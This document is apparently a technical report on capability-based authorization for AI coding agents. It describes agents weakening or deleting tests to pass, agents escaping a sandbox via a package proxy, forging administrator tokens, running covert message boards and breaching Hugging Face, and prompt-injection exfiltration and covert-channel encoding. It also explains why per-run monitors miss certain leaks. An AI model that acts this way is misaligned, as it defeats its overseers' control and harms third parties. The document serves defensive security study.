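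A Biscuit token is a list of signed blocks. The first contains the rights, and later blocks contain checks that restrict them. A holder can add a block but can't remove one without invalidating the signature. Both rights and checks use a version of Datalog, a logic language. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that a macaroon's caveat is a string of bytes, so each developer has to design a way to write and test conditions.

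With a richer language, a holder could try to add a new right to a token instead of a restriction. Biscuit's specification gives the example of a token whose first block grants read access to one file. The holder adds a block to claim read access to a second file, then requests that file. The request fails because, by default, the service's checks use only rights from the first block and facts that the service supplies.

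Each block's signature also identifies it for revocation. If a service refuses every token containing a given block, it also refuses all the tokens that holders derived from those tokens. Someone still has to maintain the list of revoked blocks and distribute it to every service that verifies tokens, which is why the Biscuit library lists revocation among its non-goals.

### MCP: tokens for one server

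The Model Context Protocol uses tokens based on OAuth, a common web standard for giving applications limited access to accounts. When the harness asks an authorization server for a token, it must name the tool server that will receive it, called the token's audience. The tool server must reject tokens with a different audience. To call another service, it must use a separate token rather than pass on the one it received. A compromised tool server therefore can't reuse the harness's token elsewhere, as long as the other servers check the audience.

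This protection is limited because authorization is optional in MCP. Even when authorization is used, tokens have a fixed audience only if the authorization server supports the feature, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

MCP tokens also tend to become broader during a task. A token has scopes, which are labels for permitted kinds of access. If a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the server's refusal should name it. A harness acting for a user should then ask for a new token that covers its previously requested scopes $S$ plus the newly required ones $C$:

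$$S_{\text{new}} = S \cup C.$$

This keeps an agent from losing permissions it needs for other operations, but an agent that needed write access for one request may therefore keep it for the rest of the session. The refusal resembles the recovery hints in Lian and colleagues' experiments, except that here the authorization server, and possibly the user, must approve the wider access.

| | Macaroon | Biscuit | MCP access token |
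|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow it | any holder | any holder, unless someone has sealed the token | the authorization server, when it issues a new one |
| Who can verify it | a service that knows the secret key | any service with the public key | the server named as its audience |
| How the issuer expresses limits | conditions in a format the service understands | rules in a logic language | an audience, scopes and an expiry time |

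The designs can be combined. In presentation slides, Madden (2024) shows macaroons that use OAuth's scope, audience and expiry time as conditions. The slides also give reasons to avoid macaroons, including a widely used library that few people like and the lack of a standard.

### What a narrower token still permits

The agent's macaroon works only for the shop's repository and only until 14:00. But that repository includes `deploy/`, so if an automatic pipeline deploys from it, the agent can still change production. In the earlier notation, $R$ still overlaps with $H$. Limiting the agent to a separate branch would help if the code host can enforce that condition. The code host can't enforce "only changes that fix the bug", because it has no reliable way to test whether a change meets that description.

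Scopes are often coarser still. The MCP specification's example of a scope is `files:write`, which doesn't specify which files. If a service offers nothing narrower, the harness has to grant that scope or put a proxy in front of the service.

Macaroons, Biscuit tokens and ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, so a service accepts them from anyone who presents them. If the agent pastes its macaroon into a bug report, any reader can use it until it expires at 14:00. A condition limiting the macaroon to one network address would stop readers elsewhere from using it, but probably not other programs on the developer's machine.

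An agent can also combine tokens. If one token permits the actions $A_1$ and another permits $A_2$, an agent with both can perform anything in $A_1 \cup A_2$, in any order. A token for reading customer records and a token for posting to a public forum are each fairly safe alone, but an agent with both can publish the records.

Finally, conditions and signatures do nothing if the service doesn't check them, and a 2026 incident involved a token that went unverified.

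### PORTICO: access that ends with its reason

An expiry time also may not match when the agent finishes. If the agent submits its fix at 13:10, the macaroon still works for another 50 minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) presents PORTICO, a reference monitor that ends temporary access when the relevant phase of a task ends.

PORTICO needs a contract for each task. The contract lists what the agent can use from the start, what else it may request, which events end each temporary grant, and what is always forbidden. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from `src/api.py` to `src/serialization.py`:

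1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and pytest.
2. It requests access to `src/serialization.py`. The contract allows this request, so PORTICO creates one handle for reading the file and another for writing it.
3. The agent edits the file through these handles.
4. The tests pass, which closes the grant. PORTICO removes the handles from the options it shows the agent.
5. If the agent tries an old handle anyway, PORTICO rejects the call before it has any effect.

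A handle is a reference that PORTICO looks up in its own records. It works only for one task, one grant, one resource and one kind of effect, so it is much closer to a capability than a file path is. The agent may remember the path and the file's contents, but neither lets it make another edit. Only events from a trusted source, such as a test run that PORTICO started, can close or renew a grant. The agent can't do either by saying that it has finished or needs more time.

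Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same times but never revoked them. The table shows how often each system permitted an action after the grant should have ended.

| Action after the grant should have ended | PORTICO | Without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file again | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Writing to a file, in prepared traces | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
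| File, git and network actions by a model instructed to reuse the access | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the first test, both systems completed all ten tasks. Since they differed only in revocation, the results show that PORTICO's revocation works as designed, but not how often an agent would reuse old access without such prompting.

In other tests, PORTICO kept agents from finishing some tasks. On coding tasks that often needed temporary access, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO, compared with 180 with a fixed list of permissions. With a version that couldn't grant more than the initial access, they completed only 21%. In a supplementary test on real Python projects, agents finished 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 without revocation. Some contracts ended access too early or provided no way to renew it, and some agents didn't ask for a new grant. Somebody also has to write the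 contracts, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes.

PORTICO's guarantee assumes that every tool call goes through it and that it correctly identifies which resources each call would affect. If it can't classify a shell command, it refuses the command or asks for approval. It can't control what the project's code does during a permitted pytest run, so it relies on a sandbox for that.

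The experiments also processed one call at a time. If several calls can run at once, PORTICO must recheck the handle immediately before each effect. Otherwise, a grant could close between the check and the write, which is the same kind of race that affects file paths.

### AGENTCAP: what to track when agents delegate

When agents delegate work, the runtime has to track several agents' credentials at once. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a signed token for each approved action and ties the token to one resource, one agent and one session. In its banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. A gateway in front of the tools checks the token before forwarding the call.

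An agent may delegate a token to a sub-agent in the same session. Let a token permit action $a$ on resource $r$, with a budget of $b$ calls, an expiry time $e$ and a limit $d$ on further delegation. The sub-agent's token must satisfy

$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d.$$

When the sub-agent makes a call, the gateway follows the chain of tokens back to the original, verifies each signature, and refuses the call if any token has been revoked. The inequalities compare each sub-agent only with its parent, so the gateway would also need to keep a shared count to stop a parent from giving its full budget to each of five sub-agents.

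Before issuing a token, AGENTCAP checks several other things that a signature can't establish:

- **Other tokens in the session.** A policy can forbid dangerous combinations, such as access to private data together with a way to send messages outside. This addresses the problem of combining tokens.
- **Earlier steps.** The policy can require the agent to have permission to check an account's balance before it gets permission to send money.
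- **The source of the arguments.** AGENTCAP rejects a payment if the recipient's name comes only from untrusted text, such as an email.
- **Past behaviour.** Each refusal or other anomaly multiplies the agent's trust score by 0.7. Starting from 0.8, three of them lower the score to 0.274. This is below the threshold of 0.3, so AGENTCAP revokes all the agent's tokens.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark also used to evaluate CaMeL. The share of successful attacks fell from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o. Without any attack, the share of completed tasks fell by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.1 with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo and a second benchmark, the attacks that still worked either required only a text reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent, or used arguments and data fields that the policy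 left unprotected.

These results come from office-style tasks such as banking and travel, and some of the rules would suit coding agents less well. The value an agent needs for a fix often comes from an error message or a project file, which a cautious policy would treat as untrusted. The trust score could also penalize ordinary retries. If AGENTCAP counted every refused connection as an anomaly, an agent that retried as often as those in Davidovich and colleagues' study would lose all its tokens long before finishing the task.

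### ResidualAuth: why current permissions aren't enough

Suppose the developer lets the orchestrator submit changes to the shop's repository, and the orchestrator passes this permission to the patcher. In a second case, the developer has also given the patcher the permission directly. Both agents can submit changes in both cases. If the developer withdraws the orchestrator's permission, the patcher should lose access in the first case but keep it in the second.

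A list of current permissions is identical in both versions, so the runtime can't use it to decide what the patcher may do next. It also needs to know who granted what to whom. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, prove how much information this can take. If a permission passes down a chain of $N$ agents, there are $N(N-1)/2$ possible additional grants that skip one or more links. None of them changes who has access now, but each can matter after a revocation. The runtime may therefore have to distinguish at least

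$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

histories, which takes $N(N-1)/2$ bits. For 20 agents this is only 190 bits, so storage isn't the problem. The risk is that a system discards the information because it looks redundant.

The designer also has to decide what happens if the orchestrator gets its permission back. Choi and colleagues analyse one rule that reactivates the patcher's old grant and another that deletes it permanently. If the developer revoked the permission because of a suspected compromise, deleting the grant seems safer.

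Language models can't be relied on to keep this record. Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of histories like the two versions above, counting a pair as solved only if the model answered both halves correctly. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs when given the full histories but none when given 256-token summaries, because the two summaries in each pair were identical. A coding agent that compresses a long session into a summary could lose the same information.

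In another test, Qwen and Gemma models updated their own notes as permissions changed, and answered 57 and 61 of 96 pairs correctly, respectively. When given an exact record instead, they answered 94 and 88 correctly. The models' notes sometimes left out information they needed, but they also gave wrong answers when the notes were sufficient.

The runtime should therefore keep the record and check it before each call. The agent attempted eight unauthorized actions in each of two sets of 128 runs. All eight went ahead in the set where the check was only advisory, and none did in the set where the runtime enforced it.

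## Misuse of authority that was granted

A runtime that keeps exact records and checks every call still permits any action the grants cover, whatever its purpose. Some repairs to the shop need changes to the tests as well as to `src/cart.py`. A developer who lets the agent edit tests for this reason also lets it weaken them, as some of CircumEval's agents did. *ImpossibleBench*, which measures how often models exploit test cases, gives the more extreme example of an agent that deletes the failing test. The harness receives a permitted write to a test file whether the agent updates, weakens or deletes a test.

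Let $v(a)$ be the information about an action $a$ that a check receives, and let $f$ be the rule it applies. If a useful action $a$ and a harmful action $b$ look the same to the check, then

$$v(a) = v(b) \ \Rightarrow\ f(v(a)) = f(v(b)),$$

so the check has to permit both or refuse both. $R$, the set of effects the agent can cause, then can't include everything the task needs while leaving out everything harmful. A harness could also pass the new text of the test to the check, but deciding whether a changed assertion is right requires knowing what the shop is supposed to do.

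### Permission to run an interpreter

Permission to run the tests is broader still, because pytest runs the project's own code. A general interpreter such as Python accepts any program as an argument, so Commey concludes that checking its arguments cannot make it safe.

Many developers grant this much authority for convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter with any arguments, which Anthropic considers practically the same. Auto mode ignores these rules, as well as rules that let a package manager run a project's scripts, so that its classifier reviews the commands. Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

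Wang's git hook exposed a gap between an approved command and its effects, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) study in *Agent Approval Laundering*. They kept the command `npm run build` fixed and changed only the project script it starts. One version worked locally, and the other fetched something from the network. A policy that receives only the command can't distinguish the two versions, even if it decides at random, because it would have the same chance of approving each.

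In 40 of 111 pairs of an approval and a recorded run, the approval's explicit fields omitted at least one kind of effect. Adding general knowledge of what each command does reduced the number of such pairs to 17, and adding the project's own scripts and settings reduced it to 13.

A harness could inspect those scripts in advance and list their predicted effects in the approval, although a sandbox works without such predictions. On 17 test workflows, this inspection reduced the number of unlisted effects from 10 to 3. However, the policy that Zhang and colleagues tested required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, and nine of the runs had no kind of effect beyond those the command alone suggested.

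### DelegateGuard's rule for child grants

The obvious response is to make each grant narrower. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, present a reference monitor that limits where data may go as well as which operations an agent may perform. Each grant is a tuple

$$G = \langle h, p, L, O, S, d, r \rangle.$$

$h$ is the agent that holds the grant and $p$ is its purpose. $L$ contains the labels of the data the agent may move, such as "confidential contract". $O$ contains the permitted operations, and $S$ contains the permitted destinations, or sinks, such as an email address or an internal note. The number $d$ limits further delegation, and $r$ records whether anyone has revoked the grant.

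An agent with grant $G_p$ can give a sub-agent the grant $G_c$ only if

$$p_c \preceq p_p,\quad L_c \subseteq L_p,\quad O_c \subseteq O_p,\quad S_c \subseteq S_p,\quad d_c < d_p,$$

where $p_c \preceq p_p$ means that the child's purpose is the same as the parent's or part of it. Revoking a grant also ends every grant derived from it.

Suppose an orchestrator has to summarise a confidential contract and asks a worker to format the summary. The worker gets permission to transform the text and send it to the user. The contract contains a malicious instruction for the worker to send the contents to an outside address. The monitor blocks this because the address isn't in $S$, and the worker can't create a sub-agent with access to the address.

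The purpose is a string, such as "contract summary/format", that accompanies each request. It doesn't show what the agent is trying to do. In tests, agents gained nothing by misstating it, because the limits on labels and sinks still applied. An honest purpose also doesn't make the content of a permitted message safe.

### A secret in a permitted public message

One of DelegateGuard's test workflows is a code review. The agent reads about an undisclosed vulnerability and then posts a review comment that outsiders can read. The task requires the agent to post review comments, so the monitor can't close that channel.

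Proposition 1 of Tran-Truong and colleagues covers any monitor that decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and history of grants, without considering the content or amount of data. If a sink is both permitted and visible to outsiders, some run sends a secret through it with the monitor's approval. The proof is short:

1. Take a harmless message that the monitor permits, with holder $h$, purpose $p$, operation $o$, labels $L$ and public sink $s$.
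2. Replace its text with the secret and leave $h$, $p$, $o$, $L$ and $s$ unchanged.
3. The monitor's decision depends only on what stayed the same, so it permits the new message too.
4. Anyone who can read $s$ now has the secret.

Whether the proposition holds for "arbitrary" secrets depends on the labels. If a trusted component labels all data correctly, a secret whose label isn't in $L$ can't pass as a harmless message. In the tests, the agent declared the labels itself and could leave one out. Even correct labels wouldn't protect the vulnerability in the code review, because the agent needs permission to handle it.

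The multi-turn experiment produced this leak. It used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in five workflows, including email, contracts and code review. Agents exchanged messages, read planted instructions, and could revise a plan after a refusal. Without restrictions, 38 of 45 attacked workflows leaked data. With DelegateGuard, 9 did, all through public review comments. Each workflow had nine attacked runs, so every attacked code review run leaked. DelegateGuard blocked every leak in the other four workflows, and all 45 harmless runs finished.

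A filter that reads the content can prevent more leaks but also block legitimate messages. In a separate test with 26 attacks, Tran-Truong and colleagues tried a filter that blocked any message containing a marker planted in the secret. It let no leaks through, while DelegateGuard let through three. But the filter also blocked four of five harmless tasks that required the agent to send that data to the user or to an internal note.

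Applying the filter only to public sinks would have avoided those four errors. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches but haven't built a combined system. A filter that matches particular text also misses encoded copies, which is how two attacks got past Commey's ZTAC.

### One surplus destination

The monitor's protection also depends on the grant that it enforces. To measure this, Tran-Truong and colleagues left the monitor unchanged and varied only the initial grant and the labels:

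| Initial grant and labels | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the task needs | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| One extra external sink | 30 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Missing labels | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Missing labels and one extra external sink | 30 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Missing permission to send data | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Extra operation that the task doesn't use | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

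With the extra sink, the monitor stopped only the 15 attacks that used revoked grants. A developer might add such a sink in case a later task needs it.

Granting the extra sink is the most dangerous mistake in the table and the hardest to notice, because every harmless task still works. If a grant is too narrow, the task fails and someone investigates. Grants will therefore tend to grow over time unless somebody checks for authority the tasks don't need.

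*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a task needs the permissions that a project's instruction files request for an agent. The tool removes one permission at a time and runs the same task with and without it. If both results pass the functional tests, the task didn't need the permission, and the tool flags the file as suspicious. It detected all 314 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless files. The method could probably find surplus sinks too, but it wouldn't flag a permission that the task needs, however badly the agent might misuse it.

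### Who writes the grant?

Grants can come from users, templates or models, and each source has a typical weakness. Users tend to grant too much, as the interpreter rules show.

DelegateGuard's prototype uses templates, which suit tasks that recur in the same form. Its design requires a person or a company rule to confirm any new external sink. This seems a good place to ask for confirmation, given the effect of one surplus sink in the experiment.

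In CapScope, a model tailors the grants to each repair, but they can still be too wide, which may explain the few attacks that still succeed. Bouras and colleagues note that enforcement can't correct a capability that the policy grants by design.

Often the request doesn't contain enough information to determine what the user has authorized. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention that limit in the request.

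Agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 34% to 63% of cases when the user's request gave a range of tickets, compared with 0% to 3% when it named the targets.

Stronger checking models didn't fix the high miss rates described earlier. With a stronger model, Codex's checker missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77. Claude Code's checker missed 1 of 24, down from 10, but this was because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage of the check, which the harness treats as a block. The checker also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23.

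Stating the missing rules reduced those errors and raised the share of tasks that ended in the right state, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. But these rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete. The experiment didn't test the partial or mistaken rules that a busy developer is likely to write.

The study also gives a reason to enforce a stated rule in ordinary code. Even with the rules in the request, Codex's checker approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, mostly because they seemed small or reversible. With a capability check, low risk wouldn't make up for poor authorisation. But the check would need reliable facts about the target. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so the harness would have to look up the owner.

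### Permitted actions that add up

Even a well-written grant can fail if the harness checks each action separately. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents on chains of three tickets that together introduce a vulnerability. In the shop, for example, one ticket could add detail to the logs and a later one could make them public. The attacks succeeded 60.1% of the time on average against models that had helped construct the benchmark, and 69.9% against the others.

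A rule that covers the whole sequence of actions can catch some of these cases. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (*Local Allow, Global Deny*, 2026) gave agents a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. Qwen3-30B exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. When each action was checked against the task's purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. With a guard that tracked the total, no runs exceeded the limit, and the guard blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, so the risk also depends on the agent.

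Some violations don't show up in any single sequence, however complete the record. Suppose a scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free but may not reveal why other times are taken. It can read the full calendar. Compare two possible runs:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Reason another slot is taken | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
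| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Both offers are correct, since both slots are free. But a colleague who knows the pattern can tell from an offer of slot 11 that the user has a confidential interview. For an assistant without randomness, let $o(f, r)$ be the slot it offers when the free times are $f$ and the hidden reasons are $r$. The policy requires

$$o(f, r) = o(f, r') \quad \text{for all } r, r',$$

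which compares two runs. A monitor that observes only run B can't tell this assistant from a harmless one that always offers slot 11. If it raises an alarm, it wrongly accuses the harmless assistant. The same argument applies to every possible run, so a monitor that examines runs separately and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind. A better model inside the monitor makes no difference.

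Pandey and colleagues tested this with nine language models as judges. When the judges saw one action at a time, eight never blocked the leaking assistant, and the ninth blocked it in 3 of 30 trials, about as often as it blocked a harmless one. Eight judges recognised the violation in all 30 trials when they saw both runs together, and the other did so in 17 trials.

The result shows that a monitor can miss such a leak, but not that agents often produce one. In 80 scheduling runs, the hidden reasons never influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6's offer.

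Capabilities could prevent the leak without detecting it. The harness could give the assistant a calendar object that returns only free and busy times, so that the reasons can't affect the offer. The assistant then couldn't use the reasons for legitimate purposes either, such as moving a less important meeting.

### Covert channels

The choice between two free slots carries one bit of information. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, studied such leaks in the setting that KeyKOS factories later addressed, where a customer runs a stranger's program on private data. The program's owner wants the data, and Lampson sorts the ways of sending it into three groups:

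- **Storage channels.** The program leaves data where its owner can find it, for instance in a temporary file. Read access can be enough if the system locks files while they are in use, because another program can detect the lock.
- **Legitimate channels.** The program hides data in an output it is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, which the owner has to receive.
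- **Covert channels.** The program uses something that nobody intended for communication. It can vary how much it computes, for example, and another program on the machine can measure the slowdown.

Capabilities close many storage channels, because a program without a reference to a shared file can't use it. Lampson also requires a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next. An agent that saves notes between tasks breaks this condition, since it could store a secret during one task and release it during another.

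A coding agent's submitted change resembles the bill, because it has to leave the boundary and the agent chooses its details. If an agent makes $n$ choices, each from $m$ options that all look acceptable, it can send up to

$$n \log_2 m$$

bits. With 16 plausible names for a branch, each name carries 4 bits, so a 128-bit key would take 32 branches. A long constant in the source code could carry the whole key at once.

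Lampson's remedy is masking, in which the customer decides what goes into each remaining channel. For example, the customer could calculate the bill in advance from published prices. A harness could likewise choose the branch names and submit changes at fixed times. The system then has to enforce these choices, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity. Lampson recognised that enforcement could take a lot of resources, and suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept a small leak.

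These channels need a sender that deliberately leaks data and a receiver who knows the encoding. An agent that is only trying to get the tests to pass has no reason to build one. Even an attacker who controls the agent will usually prefer a legitimate channel because it carries far more data.

### Which complement closes which gap

| Gap | Complement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent weakens a test | Review of the change, with a copy of the original tests that the agent can't edit | A reviewer's time, and a separate decision when a test really does need changing |
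| Private data reaches a public destination | Information-flow labels, with a content check at public destinations | Reliable labels from every data source, and some false alarms |
| Permitted steps exceed a limit together | A rule over the sequence | A stored history, and someone to set the limit |
| Hidden information influences an output | A comparison of several runs | Extra runs, and a precise statement of what may influence the output |

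Information-flow labels track data after an agent has been allowed to read it, which a capability alone doesn't do. Pandey and colleagues used the published designs of six defences to judge which of eight kinds of failure each one covered. CaMeL covered five kinds, and two systems with more detailed labels covered seven. None covered the scheduling leak, because the hidden reason affects the assistant's choice without appearing in the message. A system could label everything that a secret might have influenced, but it would then reject nearly every message the agent sent after reading the secret.

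Comparing runs has limits too. A language model's output varies from run to run, so no finite number of samples can prove that a hidden fact has no influence. Someone also has to define which differences matter. In an early analysis, Pandey and colleagues seemed to find a leak in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their software had counted a mere difference in wording as a leak.

Review catches bad work more reliably than it catches leaks. Lampson observes that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its output, while a leak usually leaves none. A reviewer can find a weakened test by comparing it with the original, but may never notice a secret encoded in an ordinary-looking change.

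A developer may also catch more by reading one finished change to the shop, with any edited tests marked, than by approving each command that produced it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but in ordinary use people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and only 3% of its permission prompts.

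## Documented incidents tested against capability designs

In 2026, two AI companies and a government institute reported that agents had acted on real systems in ways nobody asked for. Most of these agents were being tested, but the tests weren't designed to produce these outcomes. The reports are therefore a rough check on whether harm comes through authority that a capability design would have withheld.

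Four questions apply to each incident:

1. Which authority did the agent use?
2. Where did that authority come from?
3. Which design would have removed it?
4. Could the agent still have done its task?

For the second question, there are three possible answers:

- **Granted:** someone gave the agent the access on purpose, and the agent used it for something else.
- **Ambient:** the agent had the access because of where it ran or what it could read. Nobody had decided to give it this access, and it didn't have to break any protection. A credential left where the agent can read it belongs here.
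- **Flaw:** a program let the agent do something that the program's own rules forbade.

Let $h$ be the harm that occurred, $N$ the effects the task needed, and $R'$ everything the agent could have caused under a different design. The design passes if

$$h \notin R' \quad \text{and} \quad N \subseteq R'.$$

This is an easier test than containment, which would require the design to exclude every harm and not only the one that happened.

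### The package proxy in OpenAI's test environment

The best documented case occurred in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests reached the internet and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the incident in a technical report. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products.

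The agents worked in containers with tools such as a shell, Python and package installation. They got packages from a proxy, which was OpenAI's self-hosted copy of the commercial product Artifactory. The proxy could contact public package registries, so the containers didn't have to. This setup failed in several ways, although it was close to the arrangement that seemed most practical for existing development tools, with one boundary around everything and a few narrow channels through it.

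The simplest failure did not depend on a software flaw. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for fetching packages, but it also let them write files to the proxy. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't access, so it left a note on the proxy asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the proxy became a message board. In Lampson's terms, it was a storage channel. A credential that permitted only downloads would have closed this channel and still let the agents install packages.

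The proxy also became a confused deputy. By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them make it fetch material from the internet. The proxy was allowed to contact sites that the agents were not, and it used its own connection to carry out their requests. Hardy's compiler failed in the same way when it used its own license to write to a file that a user had named.

*A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), by the software company GitLab, analyses this incident and argues that an allowlist gives a program "the reach of any destination it can take over". The reference graph leads to the same conclusion. The proxy is one step from the agent and the internet is two, so $TA$, the bound from the arrangement of references alone, included the internet from the start. OpenAI was relying on the tighter bound $BA$, which assumed that the proxy would fetch only packages. Once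 that assumption failed, the arrangement of references did not block the agent's access to the internet.

### A credential that became more powerful

On June 26, agents turned the shared credential into an administrator's. The proxy's token renewal function didn't verify the signature on the token it received. As GitLab explains, these tokens contain their own scope, and the service doesn't look it up elsewhere. An agent could therefore give a token any scope it chose.

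Attenuation requires that a renewed token $c'$ permit no more than the old token $c$, written $c' \preceq c$, but the proxy issued a stronger one. Starting with a narrower credential might not have helped, because the proxy didn't enforce the limits of the credential the agents had. It would have helped to leave the renewal function out of the agents' interface, since a program that only downloads packages doesn't need it.

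In its August 12 analysis, GitLab treats the faulty renewal as part of the July escape. But according to OpenAI's technical report, published two weeks later, agents used the renewal flaw from June 26, responders blocked it on July 5 and 6, and the agents that escaped in July used other flaws in the same product.

GitLab writes that the agents compromised the proxy within roughly the first half hour of the test, but this is poor evidence of how long a comparable model would need with an unfamiliar service. The figure may be true of the July runs, but agents had been getting internet access through the proxy since May. The research model was also trained while its agents could use the message board and reach the internet this way.

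### The repair that lasted two days

Heavy use by the agents crashed the proxy on July 4. OpenAI's staff then found the administrator accounts and took the proxy offline. They rebuilt it and, in effect, narrowed the authority granted to agents by removing the shared credential from new research workloads, blocking the vulnerable functions and restricting the kinds of request that agents could make.

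The rebuilt proxy came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. Later that day, it rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. At 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent reached a public website. The cybersecurity tests had resumed only on July 7, so the agents in those tests had even less time to find a way out.

The repair closed the old route, and OpenAI reports that later attempts to gain administrator rights on July 9 failed. But the proxy still had an internet connection that agents could exploit. The agents also started a new message board by writing messages as directory names, because the restricted interface still let them create directories.

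On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, and the agent then connected through the proxy. The network boundary stopped a direct connection even from an agent with administrator rights on the machine, but it couldn't stop traffic from a service that was allowed to cross it.

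GitLab recommends blocking all proxy functions that a downloading program never uses, and letting the proxy contact only the registries it serves. OpenAI's July repair resembled the first measure. The second would have denied general internet access even to an agent that controlled the proxy's requests. However, public registries can contain malicious packages and may accept uploads.

OpenAI removed the proxy from this environment after the incident. Under its new rules, high-risk workloads cannot have "direct or transitive" internet access, but they can use a cached service for specific needs. Transitive access is access through other programs, which Miller and Shapiro count as part of an agent's authority but not its permissions.

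### Credentials that other people had left exposed

To write to other people's accounts, the agents needed credentials as well as internet access. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them on the message board, where agents in other test runs could use them. In May, agents in an unrelated training workload had found six such credentials and used some of them to create repositories and run a program on Hugging Face.

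Nobody broke into anything to get these bearer tokens. Their owners could have limited the damage by using tokens that expired quickly or covered only one repository. OpenAI could have prevented its agents from using these tokens by withholding general internet access.

The next step depended on flaws in Hugging Face's systems. An agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of the company's worker programs to reveal its settings, including production credentials. The worker was a confused deputy too, as it used its own access to answer an outsider's request. The credentials were in the worker's environment variables, where any code in the process could read them. If the worker had received only the dataset it had to open, it would have had much less to reveal.

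Agents later ran their own commands on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had administrative access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters within 13 hours of first running code on a single worker. Some of this progress didn't require exploiting a new flaw, because a compromised program held credentials for other systems.

OpenAI's own systems had a similar problem with leftover credentials. On July 13, agents obtained the key that the proxy used to sign administrator tokens. On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found the key material in a part of the proxy's storage that anyone could read and used it to make themselves a new administrator token. Revoking tokens can't end this access, because anyone with the key can issue more. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that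 agents had used for messages.

### Tasks that had no permitted solution

None of the ExploitGym tasks was meant to require the internet, since the point was to see whether a model could find an exploit without looking up the answer. A stricter boundary would therefore have left $N$ intact. But some tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the discussion.

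The May incidents had the same cause. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive but had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, it tried to reach the internet through the proxy, one of the few tools it had. CircumEval's agents were in a similar position when they had to fix a file they couldn't change.

Training had also rewarded some workarounds. OpenAI describes a task in which an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, although the page had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The training system counted this as a success. Ambient authority in a training environment can do lasting harm because it gives the model practice in looking for more authority. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training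 runs behind the research model.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. In preliminary experiments, its product harness and system prompt reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

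Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts more weight on the alert OpenAI did receive. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

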